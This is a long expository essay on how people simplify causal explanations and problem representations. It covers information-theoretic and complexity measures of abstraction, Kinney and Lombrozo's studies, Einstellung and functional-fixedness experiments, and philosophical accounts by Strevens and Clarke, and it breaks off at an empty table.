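CMI(*C*, *E*) = Σ *q*(*c*) *p*(*e* | do(*c*)) log₂ [*p*(*e* | do(*c*)) / *p*(*e*)], where the sum is over all values *c* of the cause and *e* of the effect.

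Here *q*(*c*) is the weight given to each setting of the cause, and *p*(*e* | do(*c*)) is the probability of the effect when somebody intervenes to produce that setting. The last term, *p*(*e*), is the average of those probabilities over all settings. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The information lost by a simplification is the CMI of the detailed variable minus the CMI of the simpler one.

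Suppose the pigeon pecks only at scarlet. If an experimenter shows it scarlet targets a quarter of the time, other reds a quarter of the time and other colours half the time, it pecks at a quarter of all targets.

| Variable | Setting | Weight | Chance of a peck | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | scarlet | 1/4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fine | other red | 1/4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Fine | not red | 1/2 | 0 | 0.21 |
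| Coarse | red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| Coarse | not red | 1/2 | 0 | 0.21 |

The first row, for example, is ¼ × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 0.50. The fine variable carries 0.81 bits in total and the coarse one 0.31. The grouping loses half a bit because half of the targets are red, and for those the coarse variable leaves a 50–50 guess, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the pigeon pecked at every red target, both variables would carry one bit and the grouping would lose nothing.

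The weights make a large difference. If the experimenter showed scarlet on only 1 of every 100 targets and other reds on 49, the same grouping would lose just 0.07 bits. The measure therefore depends on which interventions a person expects, as well as on what makes the pigeon peck.

The same subtraction applies to stability. Two variables with two values each, such as the mutation and the schooling, have four combinations, and dropping the schooling merges the four into two. Kinney and Lombrozo conclude that removing a variable and grouping values both merge possibilities, and that what matters is how much information about the effect is lost.

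### Groupings that lose nothing

This measure can favor a nearly empty explanation. Suppose the pigeon pecks at red targets, but also when someone offers it food or tickles it. A person could group the three causes together and explain that the pigeon pecked because something stimulated it. The grouping loses no information about pecking, because it contains exactly the things that make the pigeon peck. Judged only by simplicity and lost information, it beats "red". But it amounts to little more than "the pigeon pecked because of something that makes it peck".

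*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) raises a similar objection to proportionality. In one example, a car takes a bend at 50 miles per hour and crashes, as it would have done at any speed above 30. One possible variable has the values "over 30" and "not over 30", and another has the values "exactly 50" and "exactly 20". The second is a strange way to divide up speeds, but changing its value also changes whether the car crashes. Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality, as Woodward had defined it, gives no reason to prefer the first. Requiring the values to cover every possibility would rule out the second variable, but on Franklin-Hall's analysis it would also favour explanations so general that they are almost vacuous. The theory needs some restriction on what makes a good variable.

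(Kinney and Lombrozo's measure doesn't settle the case of the car either. They compare two variables only when one groups the values of the other, and neither of the speed variables does that.)

Lemeire and Buijsman (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose such a restriction. They suggest that a good concept can't be split into simpler ones without some drawback. They want to find the right words for what an image-recognition program responds to, but they test the proposal on pigeons.

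They make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of digits and then stops. A very short program can print 1,000 binary digits that repeat "0001", because it only needs the instruction "repeat 0001 250 times". If the 1,000 digits follow no pattern, the program has to contain the whole string, so it will be about 1,000 bits long. The Kolmogorov complexity of a set is the length of the shortest program that can take any item and report whether it belongs to the set.

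Now split a set *S* into two parts, *S*₁ and *S*₂. Lemeire and Buijsman call *S* decomposable if some split satisfies

*K*(*S*) = *K*(*S*₁) + *K*(*S*₂ | *S*₁),

where *K* is the complexity and the last term is the extra program needed for *S*₂ by someone who already has the program for *S*₁. The set of things that are red or yellow, which they call "redow", is decomposable. Its program has to test for red and then for yellow anyway, so describing the two colours separately takes no more code. The set of all squares is not decomposable. Anyone who divides it into small and large squares has to add a threshold for size, which the program for squares never needed.

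They call a variable uniform if its set is not decomposable. The best explanation of a single case uses the largest uniform set that contains the case and whose members all lead to the same outcome. When the pigeon that also responds to food and tickling pecks at a scarlet target, the best explanation is "red". "Scarlet" is uniform but smaller than necessary, and "something stimulating" can be decomposed into red, food and tickling. If the pigeon pecks at bright red, bright orange and bright yellow, the best explanation is "brightly coloured", because a single number for brightness covers all three.

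These verdicts are sensible, but nobody can calculate them in general. Mathematicians have proved that no program can find, for every string, the length of the shortest program that produces it. That length also depends on the programming language, though switching between two given languages changes it by at most a fixed constant. Lemeire and Buijsman acknowledge both problems and use their definition to argue about which of two explanations is better, without computing anything.

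The dependence on language seems the more serious problem. A fixed constant hardly matters for a string of a million digits, but it can matter for a test for "red", which may be a very short program. In a language with a built-in command for redow, redow would be as uniform as red. They also point out that the answer depends on what an observer can measure. Someone who recorded from the pigeon's brain might find that red, food and tickling all set off the same process, in which case "something stimulating" would be a good explanation.

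### When a loss matters

Proportionality can also require too much detail. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a commentary on Woodward's work, Kinney and Lombrozo imagine that smoking 20 Marlboros a day for ten years is slightly more likely to cause lung cancer than smoking 20 cigarettes of another brand. A variable that distinguishes the brands is more informative about cancer, and so more proportional. But a person who wants to avoid cancer shouldn't smoke either brand, and loses nothing by considering only whether to smoke. Woodward replied that he meant proportionality as an ideal when other things are equal. That is fair, but other things are rarely equal, because detail takes effort to learn and remember.

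Kinney and Lombrozo propose that lost information matters only if it would have changed a decision. They start from the standard definition of the value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do after observing a variable *O* than without observing it:

VOI(*O*) = Σ *p*(*o*) max E(*u* | *a*; *o*) − max E(*u* | *a*).

Here *u* is utility, *a* is an action, and "max" means the person takes the best available action. The value of the information lost is the VOI of the detailed variable minus the VOI of the simpler one.

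A variable can carry information but have no value to the person who knows it. Suppose someone wins £1 for correctly guessing whether the pigeon that pecks only at scarlet will peck at the next target. A person who knows nothing about the target does best by always guessing "no", which wins 75p on average. Knowing the exact shade guarantees the full £1, so the fine variable is worth 25p. A person who knows only whether the target is red will always be right about the other colours but has a 50–50 chance on the red ones, and so still wins 75p on average. The coarse variable is therefore worth nothing in this game, although it carries 0.31 bits. In the smoking example, the detail about brands carries information but has no value.

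(The two measures agree for someone whose only goal is to assign accurate probabilities to the effect, if a particular logarithmic rule scores the accuracy.)

Like value-guided construal, the theory weighs the usefulness of detail against the effort it requires, but it applies to people's causal beliefs in general and allows details to be grouped. It predicts that people will prefer the simpler of two causal claims when it loses no information, and that they will accept losing information that makes no difference to what they should do.

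### Six studies of causal claims

Kinney and Lombrozo tested these predictions in six online studies with 2,364 people (their figures for the separate studies add up to 2,365). The first, with 450 people, described experiments on invented insects, mushrooms or rocks. In the insect version, 70 per cent of larvae raised in a warm, dry tank developed blue wings, compared with 1 per cent of those raised in a cold tank. For a warm, humid tank, the figure was 70, 85 or 98 per cent, depending on the group of participants. People rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary, including the simple claim that a warm tank causes blue wings and the detailed claim that a warm, humid tank does.

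The second study, with 483 people, used slightly different percentages. It also had participants rate the simple claim before they saw the detailed one, to check that they weren't rating it lower just because a more precise claim appeared next to it.

| Study | Information lost by omitting humidity (bits) | People who rated the simple claim higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 21% |
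| 1 | 0.06 | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 2% |

On average, people rated the simple claim higher when humidity made no difference, and the detailed claim higher when humidity made a large difference. Both results fit the theory. But the preference for simplicity was weak. Even when humidity was irrelevant, more than 60 per cent of people either rated the two claims equally or preferred the detailed one.

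The third study, with 458 people, tested the rival explanation that people prefer claims whose cause makes a bigger difference to the chance of the effect. In the first two studies, this difference had changed along with the information lost, so Kinney and Lombrozo divided the tank's temperature into four bands and chose percentages that let them vary one without the other. Ratings varied with the information lost but not with the size of the difference.

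Kinney and Lombrozo also compared grouping with removal in all three studies and found no consistent difference. This was almost guaranteed in the first two, because merging "warm and humid" with "warm and dry" is hard to distinguish from dropping humidity. The temperature bands in the third study were a better test of grouping. One of the three sets of percentages in that study produced a difference, which they attributed to chance.

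In the fourth study, people had to stock a pharmacy with headache medicines, some of which contained an ingredient called Reptol. Type 1 Reptol helped 85 or 98 per cent of patients and Type 2 helped 70 per cent. For some participants, the manager wanted every medicine that helped at least 50 per cent of patients; for others, the threshold was 80 per cent. At the lower threshold both types qualified, so the type was irrelevant to the decision, and people rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the same claim about Type 1. At the higher threshold only Type 1 qualified, and people clearly preferred the more specific claim, especially when the two types differed more.

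This is the best evidence for the decision rule, because the medical facts were the same and only the purpose changed. The result comes from the 372 people who passed the comprehension checks. Another 408 failed them, but the pattern was similar when everyone was included.

In the fifth study, 400 people made the same kinds of decisions and then wrote down what they had learned, without the figures in front of them. They were more likely to mention that one type worked better when the distinction between types mattered, and more likely to write something like "either type of Reptol works" when it didn't. Kinney and Lombrozo take this as a sign that people had stored a simpler model. But a person who writes "either type" evidently remembers that there are two types. Summaries that didn't mention the types at all were not significantly more common when the types didn't matter.

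The sixth study tested whether people would pay more for a detailed description than for a simple one. In a role-playing game, 202 people saw a list of the healing strengths of three mushrooms and two flowers, and then had to buy a note card to use later. One card recorded only that mushrooms are stronger than flowers, and the other ranked all five remedies. When both cards cost 100 gold coins, a large majority bought the full ranking. When the ranking cost 120, many people switched to the simple card, particularly if the mushrooms were almost equally strong. In another version of the experiment, price had the same effect, but the amount of information lost had none. The price of a card is only a stand-in for the mental effort that the theory is about, because a note card takes up no space in memory.

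### What people remember of the causes they learn

People in most of these studies judged or summarised findings that someone else had set out for them. Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing causal stories*, let people discover the causes themselves and then tested what they had kept. (Shin and Gerstenberg (2023), in *Learning what matters*, had already reported the first two of the three experiments.)

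The first experiment, with 482 people, used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right kind of object on it. The objects were cubes or cylinders, in black or white. For some people, only the shape determined whether the machine lit up, and for others only the colour did. In each trial, they saw an object on the machine, predicted whether the machine was on, and found out if they were right. After 16 trials, they were unexpectedly asked which of four pictures they had just seen.

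Only about 45 per cent chose the right picture. Another 30 per cent chose a wrong object that still fitted the rule. When all cubes turned the machine on, for example, they chose a white cube instead of a black one, getting the shape right but the colour wrong. Shin and colleagues had predicted that this mistake would be more common than the opposite one, such as choosing a black cylinder. The difference was significant among people who got no feedback on the last trial (*p* = 0.01), but not quite significant among those who did (*p* = 0.06).

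A third group had only two trials, too few to learn the rule. They showed no such bias and remembered the last object better. When that object had turned the machine on, 75 per cent of them recalled it correctly, compared with 52 and 47 per cent in the two groups with longer training.

More practice had made people worse at remembering what they had just seen. Confusion from seeing the same few pictures many times can't fully explain this, because a fourth group also had 16 trials, with a rule that depended on both shape and colour, and remembered about as well as the people who had only two trials. Another possible explanation is that people remembered only their own last answer, "on" or "off", and picked an object to match.

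The second experiment avoided that problem by asking about more than the last trial. A cube slid down a ramp and stopped at one of four positions, and 359 people learned to predict whether it would cross a finish line between the second and third positions. The colours of the cube and the ramp showed how much friction each had. Both surfaces affected where the cube stopped, but one colour was enough to predict whether it would cross the line. In the surprise task, people chose the exact stopping point for every combination of cube and ramp.

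When the cube had stopped next to the line, an estimated 90 per cent of people's mistakes were on the correct side of it. People had grouped the four outcomes into two. For another group, the line was one place further on, between the third and fourth positions. When the cube had stopped at the second position, this group tended to misplace it at the third, whereas the main group tended to misplace it at the first. Contrary to prediction, the bias appeared after as few as four trials, and in the group with the moved line it was too uncertain to count when the cube had stopped at the third position.

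Someone without a causal model would make the same mistakes if they had merely learned that red goes with crossing the line. The third experiment, with 239 people, was designed to tell these two possibilities apart. Instead of an animation, people saw a picture of the cube on the ramp and then a picture of where it ended up, always to the right of the ramp. For half the people the ramp sloped down to the right, so the cube could have slid there, and for the other half it sloped down to the left, so the cube had somehow ended up on the uphill side.

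A person who only links colours to outcomes has no reason to care about this difference, and both groups learned to predict the outcome equally well. But anyone who wonders how the cube got there needs a different explanation in the second case. Perhaps someone is pushing the cubes to the right, or perhaps the ramp throws them uphill. These explanations lead to different predictions if the ramp is turned around. A pusher would still send the cubes to the right, but the ramp would now throw them to the left.

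Shin and colleagues then showed everyone ramps facing both ways, with either the ramp or the cubes in a new colour, and asked where the cubes would end up. The table shows the number of people whose answers were all consistent with one explanation.

| Ramp during training | Cubes slide down | Someone pushes them right | Ramp throws them uphill | No single story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloping down to the right | 95 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
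| Sloping down to the left | 7 | 27 | 45 | 40 |

People's knowledge that things slide downhill explains why the first group nearly all agreed while the second group split. It gave the first group an obvious story, but the second group had to make one up. Each story also corresponds to a simple rule that involves no causes, such as "always on the right" or "always on the high side", but these rules don't explain the difference between the groups.

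Shin and colleagues compared a causal model, which chooses among the three stories, with a feature model, which only links features to outcomes. The two fitted people's answers almost equally well overall, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.96, although the causal model had only seven adjustable parameters and the feature model had 16. The feature model's main failure was predicting that both groups would give mirror-image answers whenever the ramp was turned around. A weakness of the causal model is that the researchers supplied its three stories, and a third of the people who had trained on the left-sloping ramp followed none of them consistently.

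The new colours also showed that when the cube's colour had decided whether it crossed the line, people failed to learn the effect of the ramp's colour. Most of them could say which of the two familiar cubes would go further on a new grey ramp. But when they saw new grey cubes on the two familiar ramps, they split about evenly over which would go further, even though the ramp's colour had affected where the cube stopped in all 16 training trials.

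## When a simplified view of a problem gets in the way

Failing to learn the effect of the ramp's colour caused people no trouble until new cubes appeared. Psychologists have studied this kind of trouble since the 1940s, mostly with puzzles in which people settle on one way of seeing a problem and stick with it after it stops being useful.

### Three jars of water

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out a quantity of water using three jars of known size. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reproduces one problem in which jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127, jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units in B.

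The same recipe, B − A − 2C, solved all five practice problems. Luchins then gave people "critical" problems, where both the recipe and a shorter method work, and an "extinction" problem, where the recipe fails.

| Problem | A | B | C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
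| Critical | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

Filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 units solves the first critical problem. But 83 per cent of people who had done the practice problems used the long recipe on the first two critical problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those who had skipped the practice. On the extinction problem, 64 per cent of the practised group and 5 per cent of the unpractised group found no solution. Many in the practised group said there wasn't one. Psychologists call this influence of practice the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

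Someone who applies the recipe no longer looks at the jar sizes except to put them into the formula. This simplification works well for the practice problems, where the sizes don't affect which method works. On the critical problems, it only adds a couple of unnecessary pourings. The extinction problem is more worrying, because people failed to solve a problem they could easily have solved an hour earlier.

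Crooks and McNeil describe the effect as appearing across a wide variety of people and tasks. In their experiment, they gave people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell steadily as practice increased, although Luchins had reported informally that extra practice made no difference. Psychology Software Tools quotes a 1950 passage in which Luchins and Edith Luchins wrote that attempts to stop the mental set from forming, or to weaken it afterwards, had mostly failed.

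### A box that is already in use

Karl Duncker's candle problem, from the same decade, concerns an object instead of a method. As Mark Ho describes it in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, people get a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and have to mount the lit candle on the wall. Many try to tack the candle up directly or stick it on with melted wax. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People accept this as soon as they hear it, so they evidently already knew that a box can hold up a candle.

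Duncker's candle problem becomes much easier if the tacks are already out of the box. Kaplan (1988), in *AHA!*, collected the results of Duncker's experiment and of a later one in which Glucksberg and Weisberg showed people a picture of the items with different labels.

| Experiment | Condition | Solved the problem | Used the box in first solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duncker | tacks outside the box | 100% | not reported |
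| Duncker | tacks in the box | 42.9% | not reported |
| Glucksberg and Weisberg | every item labelled, including the box | 100% | 95% |
| Glucksberg and Weisberg | no labels | 85% | 65% |
| Glucksberg and Weisberg | only the tacks labelled | 77.1% | 54.3% |

Duncker had only seven people in each group, so 42.9 per cent is three people. The later experiment found an effect in the same direction, but most people solved the problem even without labels. The effect is probably real but smaller than Duncker measured, though showing people a labelled picture is not quite the same test as giving them objects on a table.

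The effect of the labels suggests that people go wrong by grouping the box and the tacks into one item, "a box of tacks", which seems useful only for its tacks. Kaplan built this idea into a small neural network in which a unit for "box of tacks" competed with separate units for "box" and "tacks". When Kaplan strengthened the separate units, to imitate the fully labelled picture, the network reached a solution on its fourth idea. Without labels, it took ten ideas. With only the tacks labelled, it produced eleven ideas and got stuck. The three versions ranked in the same order of difficulty as they do for people, but Kaplan set the strengths by hand, so much of that order was built in.

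Children seem to acquire this habit. On a similar task, six- and seven-year-olds were slower to use a box as a support if they had first seen it used as a container, but five-year-olds were not.

### The colour of the squares

In the water-jar and candle problems, people were led into the wrong representation. In the mutilated checkerboard problem, they can arrive at one on their own. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the whole board.

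People usually start by trying to place dominoes, but there are far too many arrangements to try them all. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour. After 30 dominoes, the two squares left over have the same colour, and no domino can cover them, so the dominoes cannot cover the whole board.

The representation that solves the problem is much simpler than the one people start with, because it leaves out the position of every square and keeps only the number of squares of each colour. The problem is hard because people have already left out colour, the one detail they need. Leaving it out seems safe because colour doesn't affect where a domino fits.

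Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon tested this in a 1990 paper, *In Search of Insight*, by changing how noticeable the two kinds of square were. Each person got a grid that was blank, coloured, labelled with the words "black" and "pink", or labelled with the words "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter grid solved the problem about twice as fast as those with the blank one, and needed fewer hints. The other two groups came in between. One graduate student in chemical engineering spent 18 hours on the problem and filled 61 pages of a notebook without finding the answer.

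Surprisingly, the words "bread" and "butter" work better than actual colours. Presumably people are used to a chessboard's colours and take them for decoration, whereas they don't expect to see the word "butter" there. But people may also have guessed that the experimenter put the words there for a reason, which would make the words themselves a hint.

Kaplan and Simon also found that successful solvers tended to notice what stayed the same from one failed attempt to the next, such as the colour of the two squares left over. They concluded that a puzzle like this is an ordinary search problem, but that the space is enormous and people need something to narrow it down. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* calls this the "nothing special" approach and contrasts it with theories in which the solver has to change how they represent the problem. Noticing the colours both narrows the search and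 changes the representation, so the two views are closer than they sound.

Pointing out the crucial feature doesn't always help, though. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports a study of 168 people working on a different puzzle. Hints about where to search or how to see the problem had little effect on their own.

Colour isn't always the right thing to count, either. If you remove the two squares next to one corner of a full chessboard, and two squares of the corner's colour from elsewhere, 30 squares of each colour remain. The totals give no reason to think the dominoes won't fit, but the corner square has lost both its neighbours, so no domino can cover it. Somebody who had just learned to count colours might well miss this, much as Luchins's practised group missed the short method.

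### Learning what is relevant

Chess players have an advantage on the checkerboard problem because years of play have taught them that the colours of squares matter. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the solution is on the doorstep*, found that chess players solved it more often than other people, though with less of an "aha!" feeling. They struggled about as much as everyone else on an eight-coin puzzle unrelated to chess, so they weren't just better at puzzles.

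The best-known evidence that people learn what is relevant comes from a study of physics problems. Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had taken one mechanics course to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems into groups. The undergraduates mostly grouped the problems by the objects in them, such as springs or sloping planes. The PhD students grouped them by the principle needed for the solution, so a problem about a spring could go with one about a block on a slope if conservation of energy solved both.

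Both the undergraduates and the PhD students simplified the problems by sorting them into categories, but only the PhD students' categories reliably brought together problems with the same kind of solution. An undergraduate who uses the same method whenever a spring appears will often be wrong. The study had eight people in each group, and PhD students differ from undergraduates in more than training, so it can't show exactly how people come to sort problems as the PhD students did. But the results make it hard to believe that people simply see which details of a problem are relevant.

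Expertise can itself make people inflexible. In *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave chess players positions with a familiar winning method and a better, less familiar one. The familiar method stopped even experts from finding the better one, and reduced their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. Using recordings of eye movements, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) report that players fixed on the familiar method fail to see details of the board that would have led them to the better one.

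### The cost of switching

Value-guided construal explains why people leave details out, but not why they keep leaving them out when the problem changes. According to that theory, a person should choose the best construal afresh for every maze. Ho and colleagues had already proposed that people avoid representing details. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) adds that people avoid switching from one kind of representation to another.

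Ho's example for SPSP is a building that stands in a pedestrian's way. The pedestrian could think of it as one large obstacle or as a network of rooms and corridors with a way through. The first view is nearly always good enough, since people don't normally walk through strangers' homes to get to work. But someone who always thinks of buildings as obstacles may miss a public arcade that leads straight through one.

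The experiments presented the same choice in a maze. The maze's blocks had notches in them. These weren't useful in the early mazes, so players could treat each block as solid, but in some later mazes they offered shortcuts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a notch saves a player 3 steps per maze, worth 1 point each. Keeping the notches in mind takes away 1 point per maze, and switching to a view of the blocks that includes notches takes away 4 points once. A newcomer with no habits to overcome gains 2 points per maze by attending to the notches. A player used to solid blocks must first make up the 4 points lost in switching.

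| Mazes still to come | Gain from attending to notches | Cost of switching | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | +16 |

So if only one maze is left, the experienced player is better off ignoring the shortcut, even though a newcomer should take it in the same maze.

Ho, Cohen and Griffiths ran two preregistered online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, and compared people's behaviour with that of a computer model that avoided both kinds of effort. People tended to ignore the notches when they were useless, and kept ignoring them after they became useful. The model accounted for people's good moves, bad moves and reaction times. The reaction times are useful evidence because switching should take time if it takes effort, while a player who had merely failed to notice a notch would have no reason to slow down.

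### Is it rational to be rigid?

If the theory is right, functional fixedness (the textbook name for what happens with Duncker's box) is a by-product of a sensible policy. Binz and Schulz (2021) defend Luchins's participants in a similar way. They reanalysed Luchins's conditions, which included telling people to pay more attention and putting them under time pressure. A model reproduced the effects by starting from preferences formed on earlier problems and adjusting them as far as time allowed.

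Such explanations can make any behaviour look rational. If people stick with a bad representation, a modeller can always conclude that switching would have taken too much effort. The claim that rigidity is rational is informative only if some evidence could count against it, and there are at least three places to look for such evidence.

Whether people give up a familiar idea depends partly on the stakes. If people weigh benefits against drawbacks, they should drop the idea when keeping it would be disastrous, and in chess they do. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold's study of 17 experts and 17 novices, found that all the experts and most of the novices avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. Rewards matter too. *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability* describes an experiment in which people who had been rewarded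 for switching between tasks later switched more often when they were free to choose. They may have been weighing benefits against drawbacks, or they may have formed a habit.

Researchers can separately measure how long it takes people to switch strategies. In *Switching between different cognitive strategies induces switch costs*, people could solve a problem by rotating an object either by hand or in their heads. They took about 100 milliseconds longer when a cue told them to change strategy, and over 200 milliseconds longer when they chose to change. The length of a person's delay had only a minor influence on how often they switched. A fifth of a second is small compared with the benefit of a shortcut that saves several moves. However, these people already knew both strategies, and seeing a block in a new way may be harder than going back to a familiar strategy.

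Crooks and McNeil found that people became less flexible as they practised water-jar problems. The effort of switching methods, if fixed, would be the same after 5 problems as after 40, so it can't explain this decline. Perhaps people were reasonably learning that it was pointless to look for a shorter method, but then most of the learning should come early. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate chances from experience, puts the chance of a shortcut in the next problem at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* problems without one. That is 50 per cent before any practice, 14 per cent after 5 problems and 2 per cent after 40. If flexibility really does fall in a straight line, that looks more like a strengthening habit than a sensible estimate.

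The hardest case for the theory is the chemical engineer with the 61 pages of notes. Avoiding the effort of switching can't plausibly justify 18 hours of work. The student would surely have switched to thinking about colours if the idea had come up, and the same goes for people who spend their time melting candles onto a wall. They have no better representation to switch to. In the maze experiments, the notches were in plain view the whole time, so it is more realistic to describe people as choosing between two representations. Rigidity may well be rational in the mazes but closer to bad luck on the checkerboard.

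### Explaining to someone who has left out the notch

Suppose a navigation program takes a route through a notch in a block, and a player who thinks of the blocks as solid asks why it didn't go around. An explanation in the player's terms can mention only the start, the goal and the blocks. "It was the shortest route" would be true, but the player would think the answer was wrong, because in the player's mental picture of the maze the route goes through a wall. The explanation has to mention the notch, which the player left out of that picture long ago because it didn't seem worth remembering.

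A physics novice who asks why a solution uses conservation of energy might be satisfied with "because there is a spring" and see no reason to question it. The answer is short and fits the way novices already sort problems, but it will lead to the wrong method on some later problem that has a spring. Someone who designed explanations by recording which details novices attend to, and keeping only those, would produce many answers like this one.

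## What people leave out, and want left in, when they explain

A driver on her way to the airport turns off the motorway. She chose her route after considering the roadworks, the time of the flight and a level crossing on the back road. When her passenger asks why, she says only "roadworks". The passenger might have liked to hear that the motorway is down to one lane and that the driver's brother was stuck there for fifty minutes yesterday.

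People may use one amount of detail to solve a problem, give another when they explain the solution, and prefer to hear yet another. The maze experiments measured only the detail people used. Philosophers have mostly asked how much detail an explanation should contain, and a popular answer is as little as possible.

### Only what makes a difference

In *Depth*, Strevens (2011) argues that a good scientific explanation gives just enough causal information to guarantee the outcome, or at least make it very probable.

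1. To explain an event is to describe what caused it.
2. A great many things influence any event. The moon pulls slightly on a falling apple, and the exact shape of a stone affects where the pieces of a broken window land.
3. Someone who asks why the window broke wants to know why it broke at all, and not why it broke in exactly that way.
4. Some influences affect only the way it broke. Without them, it would still have broken.
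5. Those influences therefore don't answer the question, and a good explanation omits them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes how to remove irrelevant detail from a causal explanation. To explain why a window broke, one starts with statements about the causes that together imply that it broke. One then deletes any statement that the conclusion doesn't need, and weakens the others as far as possible while the conclusion still follows.

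Suppose a boy in a red shirt throws a stone at 12 metres per second, and a stone of that weight breaks the glass at any speed above 8. An explanation of why the glass broke can leave out the shirt (removal) and replace "12 metres per second" with "more than 8 metres per second" (grouping). Saying only that the stone was moving would be too weak, because a slow stone would bounce off.

This procedure can also make an explanation too general. "Either a stone or a sonic boom hit the window" is weaker than the claim about the stone, yet it still implies that the window broke. The explanation that the pigeon pecked because of "something stimulating" had the same problem. Strevens therefore requires cohesion, meaning that the causes grouped together must be similar from the point of view of physics. The review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the procedure as a search for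 the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy.

But many accepted explanations group physically different things. "The price rose because demand rose" applies to both wheat and concert tickets. Strevens answers that such explanations treat the underlying mechanism as a black box, and would be deeper if they explained it.

Strevens's account helps explain why scientists sometimes make assumptions they know are false. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that the gas molecules never collide with each other. They do collide, but the gas would follow the law either way. Strevens suggests that physicists make the false assumption partly to tell readers that collisions don't matter, which readers might not have expected.

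Step 3 is the easiest to question. An investigator who wants to know why the glass fell inwards needs details that are removed in step 5. The account also sets a standard for explanations rather than describing how people reach everyday ones, since nobody starts from fundamental physics and deletes details. People may fall short of that standard or want something else from an explanation.

### Four ways of being abstract

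*The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, by Clarke, argues that many philosophers only appear to agree that leaving out messy detail improves an explanation. In Clarke's view, they mean different things by "abstract". In Clarke's main example, Eve hallucinates after taking 2,500 mg of mescaline, and any dose above 1,000 mg would have had the same effect on her.

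| What varies | Less abstract | More abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals that a generalisation covers | all humans | all mammals |
| Doses that a generalisation covers | 0–1 mg and 5,000–5,001 mg | all doses |
| Fact about Eve | she took exactly 2,500 mg | she took over 1,000 mg |
| Wording | (√*Q* + √*W*)(√*Q* − √*W*) > 0 | *Q* > *W* |

(The last row comes from another example, in which a gas gains energy because the heat supplied to it, *Q*, exceeds the work it does, *W*.)

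An explanation can become more abstract in one of these ways but not the others, and the benefits differ. A generalisation about all mammals can also explain the hallucinations of a monkey called Mojo, but it is debatable whether this helps anyone understand Eve's case. Saying "over 1,000 mg" does help with Eve's case, because it suggests what would have happened at 1,200 mg or 900 mg. The shorter formula is equivalent to the longer one and helps only because people find the longer one hard to read.

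Clarke considers Strevens's notion of difference-making too controversial to rely on, and instead looks at what an explanation conveys to a listener. "Eve took over 1,000 mg of mescaline and is a lawyer" is true, but someone who hears it as an explanation of Eve's hallucinations will think her profession had something to do with them. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) goes further and argues that how people communicate can account for much of what philosophers have said about explanation.

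If the problem with a detail is what it conveys, adding information can solve it as well as deleting the detail can. In another of Clarke's examples, Juliet drinks a potion and dies. "She took morphine" may make a listener think of pain relief, so it is more helpful to say that she took something that slows the heart and lungs. But "she took morphine, which can slow the heart and lungs" is at least as helpful, and it contains more detail than either of the other explanations.

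### Landslides, strawberries and vodka

In 2017, psychologists tested whether ordinary people share the philosophers' taste for abstraction. They showed 61 people a newspaper report about a landslide and asked them to rate three explanations of it:

- The abstract explanation cited fine soil particles, a steep slope and sparse vegetation.
- The concrete explanation gave the figures: particles 2/64 of an inch across, a slope of 37 degrees and 13 per cent vegetation cover.
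- The irrelevant-detail explanation repeated the concrete one and added the colour of the particles, whether the plants were edible, and where the hill was in relation to a local festival.

By Strevens's standard, people should have rated the abstract explanation highest, but they rated it lowest and gave the other two about the same ratings. Another 61 people gave the same pattern of ratings for explanations of a poor strawberry harvest. People hadn't mistaken the extra details for causes, since they rated the irrelevant items much lower as causes when the psychologists asked about each item separately. They also considered a "steep slope" at least as much a cause as a slope of 37 degrees.

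Further experiments used 12 short stories each and varied one detail at a time. In one story, Michael crashes his car after eight shots of vodka and three gin and tonics. The abstract explanation mentioned only "an excessive amount of alcohol", and the irrelevant detail was that Michael drank it at Joe's bar. People rated the explanations on a slider from "poor" to "excellent".

| People | Comparison | Average ratings |
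|---|---|---|
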